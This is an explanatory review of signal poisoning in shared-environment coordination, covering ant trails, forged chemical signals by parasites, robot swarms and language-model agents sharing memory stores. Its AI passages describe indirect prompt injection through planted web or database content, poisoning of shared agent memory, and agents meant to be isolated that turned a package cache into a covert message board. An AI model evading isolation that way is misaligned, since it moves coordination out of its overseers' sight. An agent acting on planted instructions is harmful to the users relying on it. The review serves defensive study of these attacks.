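# Signal Poisoning in Shared-Environment Communication: Attacks and Defences in Biological, Robotic and AI Groups

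## What does it mean to poison a shared environment?

Members of many groups coordinate without addressing one another. Each member leaves traces, which are lasting changes to a common medium such as the ground, a routing table or a file, and others respond to these traces when they come across them. Biologists call this stigmergy; a plainer name is shared-environment communication. Poisoning such a system means deliberately forging, altering, suppressing or flooding its traces so that the agents who rely on them act wrongly. The attacker need not contact those agents or even know which ones they are.

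Foraging ants leave the nest and wander more or less at random. An ant that finds food lays a trail of pheromone, a chemical its nestmates can smell, as it walks home. Ants setting out later tend to follow the stronger scent, and if they find food too, they lay more pheromone on the way back. Heylighen stresses in *Stigmergy*, an essay for general readers, that no ant calculates distances or compares routes. The trail contains the results of all the earlier trips, and each ant only has to respond to it.

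A shared notes file can work the same way. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), four AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses one action at a time) shared a small store where they could save a value under a name and read it back later. Their instructions described the store as a convenience for the agent's own work and mentioned no other agents. Two of the agents needed the product of two numbers, but each could work out only one of them. In one run, one agent worked out and saved 34, while its unseen partner did the same with 39. Each looked at the store again, found a value it had not written, multiplied it by its own, and submitted the correct answer, 1,326. When the researchers gave each agent a private store with the same interface, the number of runs in which both partners got the answer fell from 49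 of 50 to none. In a second, independently built version, it fell from 47 of 50 to none.

In both cases an agent writes, the medium keeps the mark, and another agent reads it, acts, and often writes something in turn.

### From termites to a general definition

The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word stigmergy in 1959 to explain how termites rebuild a damaged nest. He was addressing an old problem that Theraulaz and Bonabeau, in *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (1999), call the coordination paradox, in which each insect seems to work alone and yet the colony's work fits together. Some biologists had explained this by treating the colony as a single organism with its own laws. Others, notably Etienne Rabaud, thought that any cooperation happened by chance.

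Grassé explained termite building by the effect of the nest itself on the builders. Termites at first drop pheromone-soaked soil pellets anywhere. Once a heap happens to reach a critical size, its scent attracts termites to add more pellets, which strengthen the scent, and a pillar forms. If the termites are too sparse, the pheromone fades between visits and no pillar forms.

Later work extended the same mechanism beyond termites. *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism II* (Heylighen, 2016) defines stigmergy as any coordination in which an action leaves a trace in a medium and the trace stimulates a later action. This definition covers Wikipedia edits as well as ant trails. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (Paredes García, 2026) applies the concept to blockchains, where trading bots react to prices that other bots have just moved.

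A companion paper, Paredes García's *Axiomatic shared-medium coordination for stigmergic systems* (2026), puts the cycle in mathematical form, and the notation helps in locating an attack. Let $m_t$ be the state of the medium at step $t$. An agent performs an action $a_t$, and the medium changes to

$$m_{t+1} = D(U(m_t, a_t)),$$

where $U$ is the effect of the action and $D$ is whatever weakening the medium undergoes by itself: evaporation for a scent, expiry for a stored note, nothing at all for a file that keeps everything. Another agent $i$ then observes $O_i(m_{t+1})$, the part of the medium it can perceive, and chooses its next action from that observation alone.

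The last condition is the weak point, because if an agent's action depends only on what it perceives in the medium, whoever controls the medium, or the agent's view of it, controls the action. The formula has no term for who performed $a_t$ or whether the performer was honest. The condition is an idealisation, since real agents often know things that they did not get from the medium, and that knowledge can protect them.

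### How a trace differs from a message

A trace, unlike a message, need not have a sender or a recipient. In the Tampere University experiment of Abrahamsson and colleagues, listing the store returned only the names of entries and reading an entry returned only its value, so nothing marked which entries an agent had written itself. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes the same gap in the conversation histories that agents consult, which do not distinguish what a user typed from what an agent inferred or a tool returned. A reader in that position cannot question another writer's reliability because it does not know there was another writer.

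It matters just as much that a mark has no specified recipient. Heylighen notes that anyone can pick up a mark at any time without knowing who made it or why. This is useful to termites, but it also means that a single forged mark reaches every reader who passes.

Traces also persist after they are written, sometimes for longer than the writer does. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes one agent storing poisoned input in shared memory in the first week and a different agent triggering it later. How long the danger lasts depends on the medium. Pheromone evaporates, but a blockchain entry stays in force unless the contract governing it includes an expiry.

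Traces can also merge. The scent from many termite pellets mixes into one field, and a builder responds to its strength without knowing who contributed to it. Nobody can pick out a forged contribution afterwards. Theraulaz and Bonabeau call this quantitative stigmergy. They contrast it with qualitative stigmergy, in which different kinds of trace trigger different actions. A paper wasp, for example, is far more likely to add a cell where three walls already stand than where there are two. An attacker may therefore need many false traces to shift a total in a quantitative system, but only one mark of the wrong kind to trigger the wrong action in a qualitative one.

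Tummolini and Castelfranchi (2007) observe in *Trace Signals* that traces, unlike messages, can carry only a limited range of content. This restricts liars too, so a false scent trail can mislead ants about where to go but not much else. A note that a language model reads has no such limit, since it can contain false claims or outright instructions.

A trace does not have to be deliberate. *Testing the limits of pheromone stigmergy in high-density robot swarms* distinguishes signals, which an animal leaves in order to affect others, from cues, which affect others but may be left inadvertently. Human designers can leave cues inadvertently too. Abrahamsson and colleagues recount that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another turned a shared cache for software packages into a message board, which roughly 1,200 of them used. Nobody had built the cache as a communication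 channel, so probably nobody was guarding it as one.

### Who writes the false trace

The simplest adversary is someone outside the group who can access the medium. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes the standard case for AI, in which an attacker plants content on a public web page or in a shared database entry, and an agent later retrieves it and trusts it. If the content consists of instructions, the attack is an indirect prompt injection.

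A compromised insider is harder to keep out. *Security Challenges for Swarm Robotics* (Higgins, Tomlinson and Martin, 2008) describes a scenario in which someone captures a robot, tampers with it and returns it to the swarm. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) studies the software equivalent with a deliberately limited adversary. The adversary holds one valid account, writes only to the fields its role allows, and keeps to an ordinary volume of requests. It steals no credentials and breaks no encryption. Permissions alone give little protection here because the system permits every harmful write.

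Other threat models assume a more powerful attacker. In *Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks with Signed Trajectories* (2026), the adversary has full read and write access to the repository where agents pool records of their work, and also controls a minority of the contributing agents. It cannot interfere with the checks that readers run themselves after retrieving a record. Whether a defence works depends on assumptions like these, since a method that stops a lone outsider may not stop an attacker who controls the repository.

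Some false traces are accidental. A member of the group may have a broken sensor, a bad map or a bug. Swarm researchers use "detractor" for an agent in a swarm that lays misleading traces, whether deliberately or through malfunction.

### What an attacker can do

Forging means adding a false trace to the environment. On the blockchain task boards in *Ledger-State Stigmergy*, an agent can mark a job as claimed and never finish it. Capable workers see the claim and leave the job alone.

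Altering changes a trace that was accurate when its author left it. Smith did this in a 1978 experiment, described by Theraulaz and Bonabeau, on the mud wasp *Paralastor*. The wasp builds a funnel over its nest entrance in five stages, and the completed shape of each stage triggers the next. After the third stage was complete, Smith made a round hole in the neck of the funnel. The hole resembled the bare nest entrance that normally triggers the first stage. The wasp examined the damage several times and then built a second funnel on top of the first. This wasp was solitary and responding to its own work, but Theraulaz and Bonabeau point out that a wasp that cannot tell its own building from another's could take over at any stage. Such a wasp would presumably be misled by the same hole.

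Suppressing means removing traces or preventing agents from leaving them. An adversary who controls a shared repository can delete the record of a method that works, so later agents have to do without it. Among termites, wiping the scent from fresh pellets should keep a large colony's heaps from reaching the size at which building accelerates, as already happens in colonies with too few termites.

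Flooding adds so many traces that readers cannot find or weigh the useful ones. For example, pheromone sprayed evenly over a whole foraging ground would hide a good trail without erasing any of it. An attacker can also waste readers' time with false structure. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) describes invented links that lead AI agents in circles, and reports that the few agents that resisted false content still fell into these loops at high rates.

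An attacker can leave the traces intact but block an agent from reading them. Higgins and colleagues warn that an attacker can jam any open form of communication between robots relatively easily, including communication through the environment, which they describe as "a sort of shared memory". Strictly speaking, this is not poisoning, because the medium is unaltered and only the observation $O_i$ fails. For the agent that cannot read the trace, though, the effect is the same as if someone had erased it.

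### Eavesdropping and honest faults

Security engineers sort attacks by what the victim loses. Higgins and colleagues define integrity as nobody having altered data without authority or by mistake, availability as authorised users being able to access it when they need it, and confidentiality as it staying secret. Forging and altering damage integrity, flooding and blocking mostly damage availability, and suppression damages both.

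Eavesdropping breaches only confidentiality. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) covers attacks that reconstruct an agent's private memory from its answers, and attacks that test whether that memory contains a particular record. These attacks can seriously harm the people whose records they expose, but they need not change any traces, and agents that rely on the store still act as well as before. The distinction between eavesdropping and poisoning blurs only when an eavesdropper uses what it has learned to write a more convincing forgery.

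The distinction between attack and fault is less useful to someone reading a trace. In the Tampere experiment, the two agents that needed no partner each had to find the eighth term of a number sequence, and both saved their result under the obvious name, "eighth_term". The second write accidentally replaced the first agent's 52 with 77, which the first agent found when it returned to its entry. Sabotage would have left the store in exactly the same state. Abrahamsson and colleagues also warn that a measure that counts agents reading one another's entries can wrongly count such collisions as intentional. *SentinelAgent* (2025), a monitoring system for groups of AI agents, treats poorly specified roles and permissions as a source of threat even where there is no malicious actor.

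The collision did no harm because the agent could do the sum itself. It noted that the stored value was incorrect and submitted 52. The two agents with half a calculation each could not have made this check, because neither had the number its partner's half was calculated from. A wrong value in the store would have gone straight into their answer.

Self-correction in stigmergic systems seems to depend on whether a group's members can check a trace against something else. Heylighen claims more generally that stigmergic systems correct themselves and tolerate individual mistakes. His example is a Wikipedia reader who spots an error and fixes it, which is plausible because the reader already knows something about the subject. An ant on a false trail has no second source until it arrives and finds no food. Meanwhile, positive feedback may reinforce the error, because followers strengthen the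 traces they follow.

Intent still matters to whoever runs the system. Unlike a faulty robot, an attacker can study the defences and adapt to them, choose the worst place and time to write, and try again after a failure. A defence that copes with faults may therefore fail against an attacker. But a defence designed only to detect malice will miss accidents like the colliding names.

Decay, the loss of a trace's strength over time, limits how long a false trace can mislead unless somebody keeps renewing it. Channel separation puts different kinds or sources of signal in separate channels, so an adversary who can write to one channel does not reach the readers of another. Trust weighting gives a trace more or less influence according to its source, its track record or its agreement with other evidence. Weighting by source requires a note of who wrote what, which the Tampere store did not keep.

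## Why can a few false signals redirect a whole group?

Followers strengthen the trail they follow. This positive feedback enlarges a small difference between two trails, whatever its source, so an attacker who contributes a small fraction of the marks can still decide where most of the group goes.

### The two-branch bridge

In the standard demonstration, which involves no attacker, Jean-Louis Deneubourg and collaborators connected a nest of Argentine ants to a food source around 1990, using a bridge that split into two equally long branches. *Ant Algorithms for Discrete Optimization* (Dorigo, Di Caro and Gambardella, 1999) describes a typical trial in which the ants used both branches at first, with some swings back and forth, and then most of them converged on one. *The biological principles of swarm intelligence* (Garnier, Gautrais and Theraulaz, 2007) reports that the ants settled on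 each branch in about half of the trials.

The ants had no reason to prefer either branch. The first few chose at random, and slightly more of them took one branch, say the upper one. That branch then carried slightly more pheromone, which drew more ants, and they left more pheromone.

In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant* (Goss, Aron and Deneubourg, 1989), colonies given a short branch and a long one usually chose the short one. Garnier and colleagues explain that ants on the short branch get back sooner, so it has more scent when the next ants set out, and feedback enlarges that lead. This finds short paths efficiently, but only because early marks normally come from ants that made a quick trip. If someone else put the early marks on the long branch, the same process would favour that branch.

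### The choice rule

Deneubourg's group summarised the ants' behaviour at the fork in one formula. If the trails on the two branches have strengths $A$ and $B$, the next ant takes branch A with probability

$$P(A) = \frac{(k+A)^n}{(k+A)^n + (k+B)^n}.$$

Here, a branch's strength is the number of times ants have crossed it. The constant $k$ is the attraction of an unmarked branch. The larger $k$ is, the more pheromone it takes to shift the choice away from 50/50. The exponent $n$ sets how sharply ants favour the stronger trail.

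Dorigo and colleagues report that simulations matched the bridge results with $k$ at about 20 and $n$ at about 2. *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)* (Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues, 2012) also gives an exponent of about 2 for this experiment, but cites a value of 4 from another in which ants walked along a corridor. The exponent therefore depends on the experimental set-up.

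With $k=20$ and $n=2$, the next ant has a 52% chance of choosing A if A has one mark and B has none. The chance rises to 69% with ten marks on A and 80% with twenty. With $n=1$, twenty marks would raise it to only 67%.

### How a small attack tips the group

The following example is an illustration with chosen numbers, and no one has measured it in a colony. Let $n=2$ and $k=20$. At each step, 1% of each trail evaporates and one honest ant adds one unit of pheromone. An attacker may also add $e$ units to branch B. Writing $P$ for $P(A)$, the trails change as follows:

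$$A_{t+1} = 0.99A_t + P, \qquad B_{t+1} = 0.99B_t + (1-P) + e.$$

These equations describe average behaviour and leave out chance. A real ant would leave its whole unit of pheromone on one branch, but the model divides the unit between the branches according to the probabilities. The equations also add evaporation to the fitted rule. Dorigo and colleagues note that the original model omits it because little pheromone evaporates during an experiment of about an hour.

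Without an attacker, the two trails level off at a combined 100 units, where evaporation removes one unit per step and the ant adds one. If the group comes to favour A, it settles with about 96 units on A and 4 on B. The rule then gives $P = 116^2/(116^2+24^2)$, or about 0.96. Branch A gains about 0.96 units per step and loses 1% of 96, the same amount, so the trail holds steady with about 96% of ants choosing it.

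If the attacker now adds 0.10 units per step to B, the trails move to a new balance, with 80 units on A and 30 on B. The rule gives $P = 100^2/(100^2+50^2) = 0.80$, so A gains 0.80 units per step and loses the same amount. B loses 0.30, which the attacker's 0.10 and the honest ants' 0.20 replace. The attack reduces A's traffic, but four in five ants still use it.

At 0.11 forged units per step, this balance no longer holds. With 80 units on A and about 31 on B, A gains 0.794 units per step but loses 0.80. This small shortfall weakens A, so it attracts fewer ants, and the ants it loses strengthen B. The decline continues until only about 3% of the ants remain on A. The tipping point for these settings is about 0.1005 forged units per step, or roughly one in every eleven units laid, real and forged combined.

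When the attacker stops, the group stays on B. It settles with about 96 units there and 4 on A, the reverse of where it began, and honest ants now maintain the trail that the attacker started. Removing the attacker does not undo this lock-in. Someone would have to push the group back, for example by adding more than 0.1005 units per step to A for long enough.

The table shows the share of ants on A once the trails have settled, using the rule with $n=2$ and with $n=1$.

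| Forged units per step on B | Share on A, $n=2$ | Share on A, $n=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 92% | 44% |
| 0.10 | 80% | 40% |
| 0.11 | 3% | 39% |
| 0 again, after the attack | 4% | 50% |

An attack takes time to tip the group, especially when the attacker's rate is near the threshold. An attacker adding 0.12 units per step needs about 1,900 steps to make B's trail stronger than A's, and one adding 0.20 needs about 600. If the attack stops before then, the group drifts back to A. An operator who notices the decline early can therefore save the honest trail just by cutting off the forger, but this no longer works once most of the traffic has moved.

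The attacker's timing also matters. To overturn the settled trail in one burst, the attacker would need to put about 92 units on B. On an unmarked bridge, a single forged unit is enough in this model, because any lead grows. In a real colony, where chance also plays a part, that unit would only slightly improve the attacker's odds. *Symmetry breaking in mass-recruiting ants* also suggests, from observations of real ants, that when ants are laying little pheromone overall, the deposits of single ants have a disproportionate effect on the relative strength of the trails.

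Chance could also help an attacker against an established trail. At 0.10 forged units per step, the average model keeps 80% of the ants on A indefinitely, but this rate is close to the threshold, and a random run of ants choosing B could switch a real group to B. The threshold is best read as the forging rate at which the honest trail fails even without bad luck.

### Why the exponent matters

The attacker forges 0.11 units per step in both columns of the table. With $n=1$, the share of the group on A falls from 50% to 39%, and the effect disappears when the forging stops. With $n=2$, the share falls from 96% to 3%, and the effect remains after the forging stops. The amount of forged signal alone therefore cannot explain the size of the effect.

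If each branch starts with 50 units of pheromone and one unit is moved from B to A, evaporation removes 0.010 of that extra unit in the next step. With $n=1$, the extra unit also attracts about 0.007 units of new pheromone to A per step, which is less than evaporation removes, so the imbalance shrinks and the group returns to an even split. With $n=2$, it attracts about 0.014 units, which is more than evaporation removes, so the imbalance grows.

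The same calculation gives a general condition. If $T$ is the total amount of pheromone once the trails have levelled off, an even split is unstable when

$$(n-1)\,T > 2k.$$

Perna and colleagues state that a colony can select a single branch only if the exponent is above 1. The condition also requires this, but an exponent barely above 1 may not be enough. With $T=100$ and $k=20$, it has to exceed 1.4, because the attraction of unmarked ground keeps leading some ants to the weaker branch.

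That pull also explains why the group with $n=1$ recovers. If $k$ were zero in that group, ants would divide exactly in proportion to the existing trails, and nothing would restore an even split. A steady forger could then slowly take over all the traffic, and the split would stay where it was when the forging stopped. A proportional response protects a group only if its members sometimes explore regardless of the marks.

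The condition also means that lock-in can depend on group size. With $n=2$ and $k=20$, it requires more than 40 units of standing pheromone, which a small flow of ants may never build up. *The modelling cycle for collective animal behaviour* describes this effect in bridges whose branches lead to different food sources. When few ants leave the nest, they choose branches at random. As the flow increases, a trail forms to just one source, and at still higher flows, when the food becomes crowded, a second trail forms. Nicolis and Deneubourg (1999), in *Emerging patterns and food recruitment in ants*, extended the analysis to any number of sources and found that a colony can shift between such patterns as conditions change, even though the individual ants follow the same rules. A designer who sees no lock-in in a small test group therefore cannot assume that a busier group will avoid it.

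### Single ants are less decisive than the colony

The choice rule was fitted to the traffic of whole colonies, so it does not establish that each ant strongly overreacts to small differences in scent. Perna and colleagues tested whether individual ants do this by filming Argentine ants in an empty arena. The researchers could not see the pheromone, so they estimated its strength at each point from the number of ants that had already passed there and related these estimates to about 600,000 observed movements.

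The ants turned towards the side with more pheromone, by an average angle proportional to

$$\frac{L-R}{L+R},$$

where $L$ and $R$ are the amounts ahead of the ant on its left and right. This is a form of Weber's law, which relates the response to a difference between two stimuli to their overall size. It is a proportional response, like $n=1$, and on the face of it should not produce lock-in.

Yet when the researchers put simulated ants with this rule on a two-branch bridge, about 70% of them ended up on one branch. This happens because an ant takes many steps before it reaches the fork, each with a slight bias towards the stronger side and a random error. The biases add up while the random errors partly cancel, so a small but consistent bias can become a marked preference by the time the ant has to choose. Perna and colleagues show mathematically that this produces the S-shaped response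 described by the choice rule.

This finding suggests that inspecting a group's members may not reveal how vulnerable the group is. Each simulated ant follows a rule that sounds safe, responding in proportion to the evidence in front of it, yet the group still commits to one branch. However, the 70% figure is well below the 96% in the worked example, and Perna and colleagues caution that they measured their ants' movements in an open arena, where walls mattered less than on a bridge. The fitted rule with $n=2$ summarises bridge traffic reasonably well, but it probably shouldn't be treated as a law about ants in general.

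Tests on another species also suggest that single ants follow trails fairly loosely. *Ant foraging on complex trails* reports that black garden ants at a fork took the marked branch 62% of the time after one nestmate had marked it, and 70% after twenty had. The paper also notes that experienced ants often trust their own memory over a trail that contradicts it, with Argentine ants as a possible exception. Because the choice rule has no term for memory, a colony with many experienced foragers may be harder to mislead than the rule implies, at least while the food is where they remember it.

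### Failures without an adversary

Army ants sometimes walk in a circle until they die. Biologists call this an ant mill. It forms when a party of ants loses the scent track of the main foraging group, its members start to follow one another, and their path closes into a loop. In 1921 the naturalist William Beebe described a mill 370 metres in circumference, which took each ant two and a half hours to complete. Researchers have since reproduced mills in the laboratory.

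Garnier and colleagues list several limits on the growth of an ordinary foraging trail, including evaporation, the finite number of foragers and the exhaustion of the food. These do little to stop ants circling in a mill, where each ant follows the same sort of cue that normally leads it home. The ants renew the scent as fast as it fades, and because the loop has no end, they never reach an empty food source that might make them give up.

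Trail systems can also fail because they contain too many marks. Edmund Hunt, Simon Jones and Sabine Hauert found this in *Testing the limits of pheromone stigmergy in high-density robot swarms*. In their experiments, Kilobots, simple robots 33 millimetres across, had to spread out over an arena of three metres by two. The marks were repellent. A projector shone blue light where a camera had just seen a robot, and any robot that detected the light turned in a random direction and moved off. Each mark lasted about 140 seconds unless another robot passed over it. For comparison, the researchers ran the same swarms with robots that ignored the light and wandered at random.

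With 64 robots, the swarm using marks had visited 90% of the arena after 20 minutes, compared with 72% for the random walkers, and it occupied about 36% of the arena at any one time, compared with 30%. With 324 robots, the marks still made the robots disperse faster at the start, but both swarms ended up occupying about 65% of the arena and visiting about 97% of it.

In simulations of the same 324 robots, those that avoided the marks ended up occupying 62% of the arena, less than the 73% occupied by random walkers. The real robots showed no such loss, perhaps because they moved more erratically than the simulated ones. The physical experiment is therefore better evidence that marks stop helping in a crowd than that they make things worse.

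Broad patches of blue light formed and trapped robots inside them. A robot in the middle of a patch detected blue whichever way it turned, so it could no longer use the signal to find open space. As it tried to leave, it also laid fresh marks, which kept the patch going. In the larger swarm, the real robots trying to avoid marked areas still spent 77% of their time in them, compared with 79% for the random walkers.

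This is flooding without an attacker, since every robot followed its instructions. It differs from lock-in on the bridge, where one trail becomes too attractive, because these marks repelled the robots and lost their value once they were nearly everywhere. In further simulations, marks that faded faster reduced the harm at high densities but did not eliminate it. Hunt and colleagues suggest that crowded robots might do better if they sometimes ignored the marks or if only some robots laid them.

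## How do organisms forge and exploit each other's signals?

Forged trails work on living ants as well as in models. Regnier and Wilson (1971), in *Chemical communication and 'propaganda' in slave-maker ants*, studied ants that raid other colonies and carry off the young, which grow up to work for the raiders. The raiders follow scent trails to their target. Regnier and Wilson used extracts of the ants' bodies to lay artificial trails, which could start a raid and lead the column to a colony the researchers had picked.

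Parasites and predators that exploit ants often interfere with other signals. *Chemical strategies to deal with ants* (Akino, 2008) reviews attacks on alarm scents and on the surface scent by which ants recognise nestmates. Some of these attacks poison a shared medium, because the false signal spreads or stays where any passing ant can detect it, while others require touching the victim.

### False alarms

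An ant that meets an enemy can release an alarm scent, and nestmates who smell it flee or fight. They cannot tell from the scent who released it, so an enemy with the right chemical can raise the alarm too.

In two of the raiding species, *Formica pergandei* and *Formica subintegra*, Regnier and Wilson found that the Dufour's gland, near the tip of the abdomen, is greatly enlarged and contains large amounts of three chemicals called acetates. The raiders spray these at defending workers. The acetates act as a strong, long-lasting alarm signal that makes the raiders gather and the defenders scatter. Regnier and Wilson called such chemicals "propaganda" substances. Brandt, Heinze and colleagues (2006), in *Convergent evolution of the Dufour's gland secretion as a propaganda substance*, concluded that two other genera of slave-making ants independently evolved propaganda substances from the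 same gland.

Akino reports that defenders exposed to propaganda sometimes attack their own nestmates, as if they no longer recognised them. The parasitic wasp *Ichneumon eumerus* exploits this reaction. It lays its eggs in caterpillars that live inside ant nests, and gets past the ants by releasing a mixture of chemicals that makes them fight each other instead of the wasp.

Some of these chemicals may not be forgeries. Queens of the ant *Bothriomyrmex syrius* release chemicals that match their host's alarm scent, which distracts the workers while the queens invade. The thief ant *Solenopsis fugax* uses alkaloids from its poison gland to drive nurses away from the young before stealing them, but the alkaloids may simply be repellent. Akino notes that the physiological mechanism by which propaganda disrupts recognition is unknown. Propaganda might imitate a real signal, or it might overwhelm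 the scents that ants use to tell nestmates from intruders, which would make it closer to flooding than to forging.

Propaganda by raiding ants is a brief, local shared-medium attack. The raiders aim their scent at particular defenders, but it lingers and affects other ants that come across it.

### How ants recognise their nestmates

Ants, bees and wasps are coated in a thin, waxy layer of hydrocarbons, which probably evolved to keep water in but also identifies the insect. Different species usually have different hydrocarbons, while colonies of one species have the same hydrocarbons in different proportions (Lorenzi, 2021, *Chemically Insignificant Social Parasites Exhibit More Anti-Dehydration Behaviors than Their Hosts*). An ant compares the scent of any insect it meets with a remembered template of its colony's scent, and usually attacks if the two differ enough.

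Akino and collaborators tested this in the Japanese ant *Formica japonica*, whose scent is unusually simple, with ten hydrocarbons in two chemical classes, so the researchers could copy it from pure chemicals. Workers from other colonies attacked the copy, but workers from the colony it imitated did not. The foreign workers did not attack a blend containing only one of the two classes. The ants were therefore responding to the combination, and an organism that reproduced it could pass as a nestmate.

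The colony's scent also changes with diet, nest material and season, so a parasite that made a fixed copy would soon be out of date. But nestmates spread hydrocarbons among themselves by grooming and sharing food, which gives them a common blend, and a parasite can also pick up that blend through contact with the ants.

### A silverfish that takes its scent from ants

The silverfish *Malayatelura ponerophila* lives with a Southeast Asian army ant and steals its food. *Acquisition of chemical recognition cues facilitates integration into ant societies* (von Beeren, Schulz and colleagues, 2011) tested whether the silverfish also takes the ants' scent, and whether it needs that scent to stay safe.

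The researchers first coated 60 newly hatched ants with a hydrocarbon labelled with a heavy form of hydrogen, to distinguish it from natural hydrocarbons. The coated ants spent three days in a nest with 100 older workers, 21 silverfish and ten woodlice. By the end, the silverfish had a median of 45 nanograms of the label per square millimetre of body surface, almost the same as the coated ants (46) and about four times as much as the older workers. The woodlice had almost none, although other woodlice that the researchers coated directly held it well, so the label had not just spread to everything in the nest. The silverfish seem to have picked it up by rubbing against the young ants, which are slow and rarely aggressive.

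In the second experiment, von Beeren and colleagues kept silverfish away from ants for six or nine days. The median amount of host hydrocarbons on their bodies fell from 55 nanograms per square millimetre to 11 after six days and 14 after nine. To test how ants treated isolated silverfish, the researchers put them one at a time into nests of 200 workers from the silverfish's home colonies and recorded up to 50 encounters for each silverfish.

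| Time away from the ants | Share of silverfish that workers seized |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Six days | 26% |
| Nine days | 20% |

The seizures came disproportionately from one colony, whose workers seized all eight isolated silverfish. A broader measure of aggression, which also counted chasing, snapping and attempted stings, rose in all four colonies tested.

Isolation might have weakened the silverfish or given them a strange new smell, so the researchers ran two controls. They let some isolated silverfish spend 24 hours with young ants before the test. These silverfish regained much of the host's scent, and workers attacked them less than silverfish without this contact. The researchers also isolated ordinary ant workers, which make their own hydrocarbons, for nine days. When these ants returned, only five of 2,777 encounters were aggressive, compared with three of 2,282 for ants that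 had never left. Together, these results strongly suggest that losing the stolen scent caused the attacks, although the researchers could not establish which feature of the scent mattered.

The silverfish deceives an ant only when the ant touches it and detects the scent on its body. It does not alter a shared medium.

### Making a copy, or carrying almost no scent

Some parasites make their own chemical disguise. According to Akino, caterpillars of the Alcon blue butterfly produce hydrocarbons typical of the ant *Myrmica schencki* before the ants adopt them. To test whether the scent alone could fool the ants, researchers put it on glass dummies, which the workers picked up and carried. The caterpillar can therefore enter a nest without having to survive close contact with suspicious ants beforehand. A cricket that takes its scent from the ants faces that risk each time it moves to a new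 colony, where it relies on its speed to dodge attacks for up to about a week while it acquires the new scent.

Other parasites carry very little scent, which biologists call chemical insignificance. Ant parasites are often almost odourless when they enter a colony and take on its scent later (Lenoir and colleagues, 2001). The parasitic paper wasp *Polistes atrimandibularis* has about a fifth as much hydrocarbon on its body as its host, and the amount stays low all summer. Lorenzi explains that this may keep the parasite's scent near or below the level its hosts can detect.

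A weak scent does not protect every intruder. The isolated silverfish had only about a tenth as much hydrocarbon as ant workers, yet the ants attacked them more. The remaining hydrocarbons may have been in the wrong proportions, or these ants may be more sensitive than the wasps.

Chemical insignificance also has a likely drawback, since the hydrocarbons keep the insect from drying out. In 89 hours of video from 45 nests, Lorenzi found that the parasitic wasps were less active than their hosts and rested more often on the shaded back of the nest. Their dominance might explain the lower activity, but dominant wasps usually rest at the front. The parasites' behaviour is consistent with a need to save water, though Lorenzi did not measure water loss and describes the evidence as correlational.

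### An ant that imitates queens in two ways

*Myrmica karavajevi* is an inquiline, an ant that lives permanently in the nests of another ant species. It has no workers, so its queens depend on the host's workers to raise their young. Casacci, Barbero and colleagues (2021), in *The Inquiline Ant Myrmica karavajevi Uses Both Chemical and Vibroacoustic Deception Mechanisms*, examined its scent, its vibrations and the treatment of its young.

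Parasite queens had the same 45 hydrocarbons as host queens, in similar but not identical amounts. When Casacci and colleagues used a statistical model to sort ants by scent, it misclassified parasite queens as host queens 27% of the time. The disguise is therefore imperfect by laboratory standards, but ants may not distinguish scents as the model does. The parasites resembled host queens from their own nest no more closely than those from other nests. This suggests that they make the scent themselves, but the researchers had too few ants to test this by isolating some.

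*Myrmica* ants also produce vibrations by scraping a ridged organ on the abdomen. The parasite queens' vibrations differed measurably from those of both host queens and host workers, but were closer to those of host queens. The researchers played recordings to 360 host workers, in groups of ten, through speakers beneath them. The workers walked onto the speaker, touched it with their antennae and stayed on it most often when it played recordings of either kind of queen, and the researchers found no difference between the responses to the two. White noise drove some workers away.

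Casacci and colleagues shone a bright light on a chamber containing nine host workers and nine pupae, so that the workers would carry the pupae to a dark chamber next door. Over nine trials, workers tended to rescue the parasite's pupae first, then their own colony's queen pupae, then worker pupae.

These results show that the parasite's young get priority, but not why. The workers were rescuing pupae, whereas the researchers studied the scent and vibrations of adult queens. They also did not present a scent and a vibration together, so it remains unclear whether two forms of deception work better than one. The playback is good evidence that the vibrations alone can attract workers. Vibrations travel through the nest and can reach several ants at once, but unlike a forged trail, they leave no trace when they stop.

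### Changing the smell of the nest

Parasitic wasps can also alter the nest itself. Paper wasps build their nests from chewed plant fibre and rub their abdomens over the surface, leaving their hydrocarbons on it. Young wasps learn their colony's scent from the nest soon after they emerge, and use it to judge which wasps to accept.

Elia, Blancato and colleagues (2017), in *Nest signature changes throughout colony cycle and after social parasite invasion*, followed 129 colonies of the paper wasp *Polistes biglumis* in the western Alps through one summer. The parasite *Polistes atrimandibularis*, which has little scent of its own, invaded 40 of them. It subdues the founding female and makes her raise its young. The researchers cut small pieces of paper from the nests about once a week and compared the invaded nests with 15 that stayed under their founders' control.

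Three hydrocarbons typical of the parasite appeared on the invaded nests within about a week. They soon faded as the parasite's scent came to match its host's, then returned near the end of the season when its daughters emerged. The uninvaded nests had none of the three.

Such marks could alter the scent template that young wasps learn to use to recognise their colony. A parasite that copies a colony's scent has to match this template, but one that changes the nest's scent might shift the template towards its own scent. Earlier experiments make this plausible. Honeybees became more tolerant of outsiders after researchers swapped wax combs between colonies. Carpenter ants given soil from another colony's nest came to smell more like that colony, whose members then attacked them less.

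For the paper wasps, however, the effect remains unproven. Hosts in invaded colonies do make more recognition errors, but Elia and colleagues did not test whether the marks on the nest cause them. The parasite may leave its hydrocarbons on the nest simply by moving around. The researchers also suggest the marks might calm the hosts or hide the parasite's scent, and call for experiments to find out.

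Nest scent can also help a parasite that doesn't alter the nest. Oi, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Hydrocarbon Signatures of the Ectoparasitoid Sphecophaga vesparum Shows Wasp Host Dependency*, found that a wasp whose larvae eat the young of other wasps partly matches its host's scent. They suggest that it picks up hydrocarbons from the walls of the nest cell where it grows, or from its food, but they did not test whether the resemblance fools the hosts.

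Of the insect cases, the marked nest most closely resembles poisoning a shared environment, because the parasite leaves a lasting change on a surface that the whole colony uses, and a wasp can detect it without meeting the parasite.

### Interfering with quorum sensing

Many bacteria coordinate through quorum sensing. Each cell releases a chemical into its surroundings, and the chemical's concentration rises as the cells multiply. Above a threshold, the cells change their behaviour together. This lets them delay an activity that would be useless for a few cells, such as releasing enzymes to break down a plant, until there are enough of them.

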